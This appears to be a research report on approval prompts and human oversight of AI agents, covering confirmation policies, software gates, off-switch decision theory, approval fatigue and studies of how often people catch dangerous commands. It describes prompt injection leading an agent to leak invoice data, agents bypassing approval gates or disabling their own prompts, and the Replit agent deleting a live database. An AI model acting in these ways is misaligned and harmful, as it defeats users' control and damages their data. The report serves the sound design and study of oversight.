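In a separate test on 162 research questions, a language model played a user who had a human-written method for solving each one. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with this simulated user. The simulated user could comment on the plan, but it also answered questions along the way and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the result doesn't show how much the planning contributed. The test also didn't measure whether the user's involvement prevented harm.

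People can check a coding agent's work after approving its plan. Devin, for example, presents a plan, does the work, and then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can read before adding them to the main code. A reviewer who approved a vague plan can still reject the result. Once an email is sent, the recipient has it, so reviewing only the plan is riskier for email than for code. Asking for approval just before sending removes most of that added risk.

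### OpenAI's confirmations and supervised mode

Magentic-UI asks for approval at the start, but OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do as much safe work as it can and ask just before the risky step. Its guide divides actions into three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Sending a message; deleting data; making a payment; changing who can see a file |
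| Permission in the original request can be enough | Uploading, moving or renaming a file; logging in to a site the user asked it to visit |

Under these rules, the user's request to send the March budget could be enough for the agent to attach the file, but the agent would still have to ask before sending the email. This seems sensible, because the user has not yet seen the agent's wording or the address it chose. But an agent that asks only at the end may spend an hour on the wrong document before anyone notices. Showing the user a short plan at the start and asking again before sending would catch both kinds of mistake.

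The guide also limits whose words count as permission. If the accountant's last email includes the sentence "please include the payroll file", the agent should not treat that as approval from the user, because an attacker could have written it. When several risky steps are imminent and clearly defined, the agent may put them in one prompt, but it should not include later steps that are still vague.

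ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, follows a similar pattern when it uses a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks by default before it visits a new website. It is also designed to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as confirming a booking, even if the user has already allowed the website.

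When ChatGPT uses a connected email account, it may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. Depending on the account, the user can refuse, allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions, or always allow supported actions. Members of employer-managed workspaces cannot choose "Always allow", and no user can choose it for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without showing a prompt.

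OpenAI's low-risk setting is a fairly new kind of compromise. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted the risk screening researchers had proposed, in which software estimates the danger of each action and asks the user only about the most dangerous ones. The setting comes close to that. It should reduce prompts, but the user has to trust OpenAI's judgement of what counts as low risk.

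Some OpenAI agents have also required users to supervise them on sensitive websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" in an agent that ChatGPT Work has since replaced. In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent pauses on sites such as banks to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

Under supervision, the agent acts while the user watches, so the user has to notice a mistake and interrupt before the next click. The user may be looking without paying attention, like the driver of a hands-off car. But a watching user may catch a suspicious series of small steps that no single approval prompt would reveal. For one irreversible click, a prompt is better because the agent waits for the user's approval.

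Having to supervise an agent removes much of the reason for using one. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser instead keeps working after the user closes their computer, and pauses when it needs an answer. The user is free to do something else, but relies on the agent to recognise which actions to ask about.

### An instruction to ask and a gate that enforces it

A user who wants to approve every email can tell the agent, "Ask me before you send anything." The model will usually comply, but if it calls the email tool without asking, the message still goes out.

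The instruction can fail in several ways. The model may accept a meeting invitation without accounting for the email that this also sends. In a long conversation, the harness may drop the instruction when it shortens earlier text to make room. A web page or message may contain hidden instructions for the model to ignore its earlier ones, an attack known as prompt injection.

A gate is a check in software outside the model. The harness holds every call to the email tool until the user answers, and the model cannot supply that answer itself. The email is therefore held even if the model loses track of the instruction to ask first, misinterprets it, or follows an attacker's text instead.

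An instruction telling the model to ask and a check enforced by the harness can look identical to the user, who sees a question in either case. They differ in what happens if the model doesn't ask. Suppose someone has an agent sort an old inbox and tells it to confirm before deleting anything. If the agent's mail connection permits deletion without a check, protecting the inbox depends on the model following that instruction. If the harness holds each deletion for approval, or the connection only allows reading, the model can't delete anything on its own even if it ignores the instruction.

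Wang and colleagues classified 14 sets of written rules in agent products and found that 5 depended on the model to follow them. These include the files where users of Claude Code and the code editor Cursor write standing instructions in plain language. Both products also have enforced controls. OpenAI gives developers sample wording that tells a model when to ask, and advises them to list the websites and actions an agent may use and block everything else. The sample wording helps the model ask at the right times, but if the model fails to ask when it should, only the block still works.

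Magentic-UI combines the two. When its developers have marked an action as always irreversible, a fixed rule triggers the prompt. When an action is only maybe irreversible, the prompt appears only if the second model judges it necessary. The software reliably holds the click on "Send" once that model has flagged it, but an attacker who fools the model can prevent the prompt from appearing. (Some newer products let a model approve actions in the user's place.)

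An approval requirement also has to be one that the agent can't switch off. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run large computations on shared computers. At its default setting, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It always has to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because its permission settings are stored there and an agent that could change them might switch off its own prompts. The agent also needs approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

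The approval requirement also has to cover every route to the same result. An agent that must ask before using its email tool might still be able to write a short program that sends the message directly. It could do this without bad intent, since a model that gets an error from one method often tries another. Restricting the agent's network access blocks that route.

Limits on access also help when the user approves an action by mistake. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' security tests, the user told Magentic-UI to read a private key, a secret file that gives access to other computers. The agent asked for permission, but even when the user said yes, it could not read the key because the file was outside its sandbox.

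In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox so permissive that it let the agent change live data during development work. Read-only access to that database would have prevented the deletion, whatever commands the agent issued.

Companies can set limits of this kind for their staff. OpenAI's ChatGPT has separate settings for what a connected app can do and when ChatGPT asks for approval. An administrator could let an email app read messages but not send them, so no employee could approve a bad email by mistake.

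People who use agents on their own often have less protection. Wang and colleagues point out that the most reliable controls tend to require configuration files, code or administrator rights. Ordinary users write their rules in plain language and depend on the model to follow them. A menu with a choice such as "Always ask" would let them require an agent to get approval before acting, without programming, provided that software outside the model enforces it.

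## Calculating when asking is worth the interruption

A user who sets an agent to "Always ask" is asked to approve every action, including many that nobody would refuse. Each prompt takes time to read and may interrupt other work. Decision theory provides a way to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of the user's answer. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best choice is the option with the highest expected value.

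### Act, ask or do nothing

Interface designers were already using this method in 1999. That year, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to add a meeting to their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

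The values below are illustrative:

| Option | If the user wants an appointment | If the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is never very bad either. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected values are:

- Act: p
- Ask: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p)
- Do nothing: 0.2p + 1.0(1 − p)

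Asking is as good as doing nothing when p is 0.30, and as good as acting when p is 0.875. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.30, ask when p is between 0.30 and 0.875, and act when p is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should act only when p is above about 0.56.

One formula gives all these thresholds:

p* = L / (L + M)

For any two options, L is how much worse the bolder one is if the user doesn't want the action, and M is how much better it is if they do. The bolder option is the better choice when the probability that the user wants the action is above L/(L + M). For acting rather than asking, L is 0.7 and M is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

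The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, a question is more disruptive, and its values might fall to 0.8 and 0.4. The program should then ask only between 50% and 67%. A mistaken action that does serious damage, such as deleting the wrong folder, might have a value of −20 instead of 0. The threshold for acting without asking then rises to 99.5%.

LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds. It also delayed its offers, because Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a longer message before they accepted help. If the user didn't answer a question, the program withdrew it and did nothing.

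LookOut could ask only one kind of question, but an agent built on a language model can ask about anything. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also chooses the question. Suppose an agent must book one of two flights, and the one the user prefers is worth 10 points and the other nothing. If the agent is 60% sure that the user prefers the earlier flight, booking it now has an expected value of 6 points. Asking first raises that to 10, so the question is worth 4 points. If the agent were 95% sure, the question would be worth only 0.5 points. If interrupting the user subtracts 1 point, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second.

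The method has a language model estimate these probabilities and simulate the user's answers. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

A later test was less favourable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models customer-service tasks with simulated users and measured how much attention their questions required. Each question counted as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was unnecessary. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgement of which had taken more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

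| How the agent decides to ask | Task score (0–100) | Attention cost (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Adapted value-of-information rule | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Cap of one to three questions (average) | 44.7 | 13.7 |

The adapted rule saved no attention, while a simple cap on questions more than halved the attention used and kept about 90% of the task score. Unlike a formula, a cap doesn't depend on the quality of estimates. But a cap would be dangerous for approval prompts, because the agent might use up its questions before it reached the riskiest action. Zhang and colleagues capped only optional questions, not the confirmations that the task rules required.

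### Letting the person decide

Unlike a request for clarification, a request for approval lets the person stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it is worthwhile for a machine to allow this. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, as with an approval prompt. The model assumes that the announcement is binding, meaning that a robot allowed to go ahead does exactly what it announced.

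The robot's aim is to benefit the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Call that value U. It is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm, and switching off is worth zero. Without asking, the best the robot can do is act if U is positive on average and otherwise switch off, which gives max(E[U], 0). (E means the average over everything the robot considers possible.) A rational person who knows U allows the action only when it helps, so asking gives E[max(U, 0)]. Asking can't do worse:

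E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero, so its average can't be less than zero or the average of U.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. If the robot asks first, a rational person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value rises to 8, a gain of 6. The gain would be zero if the robot were certain that the action was good, because the person would never stop it.

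A robot's uncertainty should match what it has reason to doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that always keeping a robot very unsure for safety's sake would make it less useful, because it would ignore good evidence about what people want.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes allow harmful actions and refuse good ones. In the same example, suppose the person stops a share d of harmful actions (the catch rate) and refuses a share r of good ones. The gain from asking is then 6d − 8r.

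| Harmful actions stopped (d) | Good actions refused (r) | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the person's answers are unrelated to whether the action is harmful, and asking makes the outcome slightly worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

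They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises, on average, as U increases. C is the probability that they overrule what the robot would have done on its own. Asking is therefore most valuable when the robot is very uncertain and the person's answers depend strongly on how good the action is. If the person answers at random, S is zero and the gain can't be positive. If they always click "allow" and the robot would have acted anyway, both terms are zero and the prompt only wastes time.

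The paper's model of human error is fairly optimistic. It assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, so they rarely allow a disaster. That may hold for someone who reads every prompt and sometimes misjudges a close call, but someone who has stopped reading will allow a disastrous command as readily as a trivial one.

The game also assumes that asking has no downside. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that when it does have one, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The paper describes a household robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be almost useless. Asking about a whole plan would mean fewer questions, but people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a small step.

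*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. In the paper's example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two equally likely versions of the user's operating system. The agent knows which version the code needs, and the user knows which version the computer has.

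| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "May I run this code?" without giving the code's version. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average result is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should allow it, because the average is +2. The expected value is then 1. Even with a perfectly rational user, it rises to 1.75 if the agent asks only about version 2.0 code and runs version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result there is only −1.

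A better prompt would remove the reason to act without asking. If it stated which version the code needed, the user could choose correctly every time, and the expected value would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can share everything it knows, the other can safely decide alone. Partial information is less dependable, and in some of their examples, letting the two sides exchange a little more information leads the best agent to ask less often. Many coding agents show users one line of raw command and therefore lose much of the value of asking.

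### A rule for one approval prompt

Adding a cost for the interruption turns the off-switch calculation into a rule for a single prompt. It needs six quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is harmful.
- H is the harm it would do.
- d is the catch rate.
- B is the benefit of the action if it is harmless.
- r is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless actions that the person stops.
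- c is the cost of the person's attention, including any delay while the agent waits.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is:

(1 − p)B − pH

If it asks first, the person stops some of the harmful actions and some of the harmless ones:

(1 − p)(1 − r)B − p(1 − d)H − c

Asking is better than acting when the second expression is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·r·B

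The left side is the harm the person is expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden of interrupting them plus the benefit lost through false refusals.

As an illustration, suppose an action has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, a prompt costs 1 unit of attention, and the person refuses 8.3% of harmless actions, each worth 5 units. Asking then costs 1 + 0.99 × 0.083 × 5, or about 1.41 units. The saving depends on the catch rate:

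| Catch rate | Harm prevented per prompt | Net gain from asking | Chance of harm above which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.00 | +8.59 | 0.14% |
| 45% | 4.50 | +3.09 | 0.31% |
| 14.1% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.91 | 2.8% |

Asking is easily worthwhile at a 45% catch rate, but at 5% the loss from interruptions is almost three times the loss prevented. Catch rates can be low in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. This is close to the break-even rate in the table only by coincidence, because the other numbers are invented.

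The result also depends on the other quantities. If a harmless action were worth 50 units instead of 5, asking would lose about 5.11 units, and even a 45% catch rate would not justify it. If the chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, a 45% catch rate would save only 0.45 units. An agent that underestimated the danger tenfold would therefore skip a prompt it should have shown. This is another reason to have a fixed rule trigger the prompt for the most harmful kinds of action.

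The rule compares asking only with going ahead, but an administrator could also bar the action. In the example, barring it would prevent 10 units of expected harm and lose 4.95 units of benefit, a net gain of 5.05, which is better than asking a person with a 45% catch rate. Asking becomes the best of the three options only when the catch rate is above about 65%. However, a coding agent that can't run any commands is of little use, so barring a whole type of action may lose far more benefit than the figure for one action suggests.

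### Where to put checks in a long task

For a task with many steps, a designer has to decide where to interrupt as well as whether to. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise agents that booked travel, edited images, filled in spreadsheets and did similar work. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. When something had gone wrong, people mostly went through the same cycle:

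1. **Confirm.** They compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it was wrong, they went back to the beginning and looked through the steps until they found the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

Frequent checks mean more time spent confirming, while infrequent ones mean more time diagnosing and redoing. Zhou and colleagues calculate the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

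T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake by j) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time still needed from step j if the user checks at the best points from there on. If the first mistake was at step m, the user knows that all earlier steps are right, so the calculation continues from step m − 1. A computer works backwards from the last step to find the best next check for each starting point.

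In the paper's five-step example, the agent gets each step right with probability 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5, so the user looks early, just after the two least reliable steps. By the formula, this takes about 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. (These figures leave out the agent's first attempt at each step and the time to explain corrections, which don't affect the choice of schedule.)

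The checks are further apart when confirming takes longer or the agent is more accurate. In a simulated 16-step task, the program placed a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, when the agent was right 99% of the time.

Forty-eight people then tried the schedules on a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did a task with intermediate checks and a similar task with a check only at the end. The researchers planted a mistake at the same point in both.

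| | Check at the end | Intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 s | 228.9 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 15% | 81% |

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%. They saved about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Participants also spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they had fewer steps to consider.

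Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, so the time saving applies to tasks that go wrong. When an agent makes no mistakes, extra checks can only add time. The experiment also didn't compare the calculated schedule with a simpler one, such as a check every four steps. In separate simulations, the schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. Choosing a sensible number of checks therefore seems to matter more than choosing exactly where they go.

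The method assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that a mistake spoils the steps after it, and that users who don't know the task well will search from the last verified step. It also assumes that people notice every mistake when they check, but the eight participants in the earlier study failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

Most importantly for safety, the method assumes that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. Its checks come after a step, so they can catch a wrong item in a shopping cart before the user pays, but they can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. A sensible design would use their schedule for reversible work and add an approval prompt immediately before any step that can't be undone.

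### When attention runs out

Each prompt can make a person's later answers less reliable, because someone who has just answered fifty may read the next one less carefully. This decline is called approval fatigue, and the one-prompt rule leaves it out by treating the catch rate as fixed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that considers how much a human expert has already reviewed when deciding which cases to pass to them. In tests with assumed patterns of fatigue, the program did better than methods that treat people's accuracy as constant.

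Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to approval prompts for coding agents. The study is a simulation with no human reviewers. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach a capacity of C reviews, and then gets worse:

Catch rate after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 prompts, but the share of dangerous actions it catches then falls to 60% by the 45th prompt and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tested this simulated reviewer on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer.

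| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about too few actions lets dangerous ones past the guard, but asking about too many tires the reviewer. In all three cases, asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions was safer than asking about all of them. When Turan left out fatigue and counted only the guard's own errors, asking about almost everything minimized losses.

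Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed form of fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The reviewer in the model never recovers from fatigue, although real users take breaks. The mix of actions is also unusual, since two-thirds were dangerous and many were deliberately hard to judge. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best share of actions to ask about could be much lower if the guard can identify the dangerous ones. The exact percentages are therefore of little use to a designer.

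It is also hard to say which actions are dangerous. One author labelled all 125. When Turan had a language model relabel them as three different reviewers, it rated 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than this, but a company would have to settle such disagreements before it could measure a catch rate or a false refusal rate.

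Even so, the one-prompt rule leaves out the effect of fatigue. Suppose the reviewer is already past capacity, each extra prompt lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, and 20 more prompts are still to come. If each of those actions carries 10 units of expected harm, as in the earlier example, one extra prompt lets through 20 × 0.02 × 10 = 4 more units of expected harm later. The total loss from asking rises from 1.41 to 5.41 units, which is more than the 4.50 units that a 45% catch rate prevents. An agent whose user has many prompts ahead should therefore skip prompts that are only just worthwhile and save the user's attention for riskier actions.

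## What people catch when they are asked to approve

The simulated reviewer in Turan's study catches every dangerous action until simulated fatigue sets in, but real people miss many from the start. Researchers knew this about security messages long before people had software agents to supervise. In 2012, for example, Felt and colleagues reported in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions a phone displayed before installing an app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other early work, which found that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembled familiar boilerplate, and that browser warnings worked much better with some designs than others.

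The usual explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it. Approval prompts are especially likely to cause this because nearly all of them concern something the user wants done. Someone who has clicked "allow" a hundred times without reading has probably made the right choice nearly every time.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93%. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single action, users refuse 39% of the time.

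Neither approvals nor refusals show what share of dangerous actions people catch. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Anthropic doesn't report why users refused plans. Some of those plans may have been dangerous, but users also refuse plans that aren't what they wanted.

Users' settings are better evidence of impatience with prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules can be narrow, but 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

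Developers describe similar habits in surveys. When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 developers how they handle permission requests, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete files or gain higher privileges.

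Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to take more care when approving their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

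In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records of reviewers' behavior, rather than self-reports, to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Between people's earliest and latest reviews, the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they can't rule this out.

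### One dangerous command in a coding session

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. For Anthropic's test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

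The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

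Together, the testers and the software would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the software alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed (about 5%), so they were even less reliable when a second check was most needed.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

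With so many testers, chance alone would shift the overall rate by only about 2 percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being watched may have made them more careful. A developer looking after a live database might do much better than 13.6%. Because each tester faced only one dangerous command, the test can't show whether some people are consistently better at catching them than others. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

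The company was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the default. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about prompt injection. Someone outside the company should also repeat the tester study, ideally with developers working on their own projects.

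Anthropic's data comes from real use rather than an artificial setting, but it has other weaknesses. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random and may have used the two for different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

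### Fewer prompts

Showing people fewer prompts, to wear down their attention less, could have helped them catch only slightly more in Anthropic's test. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, their catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a way to reduce prompts. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who set them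 stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged every action.

The rules did little because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most unwanted actions still led to a prompt. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, so the experiment can't show that fewer prompts made people less careful. But it does show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself.

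In a third group, where a model reviewed the actions, about 54% of the unwanted ones were stopped, close to the result for people who judged every action. Anthropic's test found a far larger gap between people and software. The size of the gap seems to depend on the task, since Yan's participants judged everyday actions such as sending a message, while Anthropic's testers judged computer commands in the middle of other work.

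Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports involved both. These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. But they do show that approval can fail because the user has turned off the prompts, which a test of catch rates leaves out.

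Showing people fewer approval prompts might therefore prevent harm mainly by giving them less reason to turn the prompts off, even if they don't read the remaining ones more carefully. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested this inference. Sandboxing in Claude Code reduces the number of prompts, but that doesn't show whether people caught more of the dangerous commands they were still asked to approve.

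### Whole plans

The 39% refusal rate suggests that people think harder about plans than about commands. This is probably because a plan is usually in plain language, a task may need only one, and the plan arrives before the user has turned to something else. But Anthropic didn't hide dangerous steps in plans as it did with commands, so the refusal rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

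People may also miss mistakes in the details. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the difficulty of the questions may explain some of the difference.

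When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could easily happen with a plan, which describes a process that hasn't started yet. "Find the budget, check it and send it to the accountant" is a sensible plan whether the agent later opens the March file or the February one. People reviewing a plan are therefore more likely to catch a wrong approach than a wrong file. This is also an inference, since the participants in this study judged finished answers.

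### Consequences in place of commands

Even someone who reads every prompt carefully may approve something harmful if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command that runs a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. A prompt that showed the old word and the new one would have been much easier to judge.

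Sometimes the information an approver needs is in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

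The researchers tested four approval screens with examples of this kind as well as simpler ones. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient. The full log also included the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a short statement. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether that was allowed.

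Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which made 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
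| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

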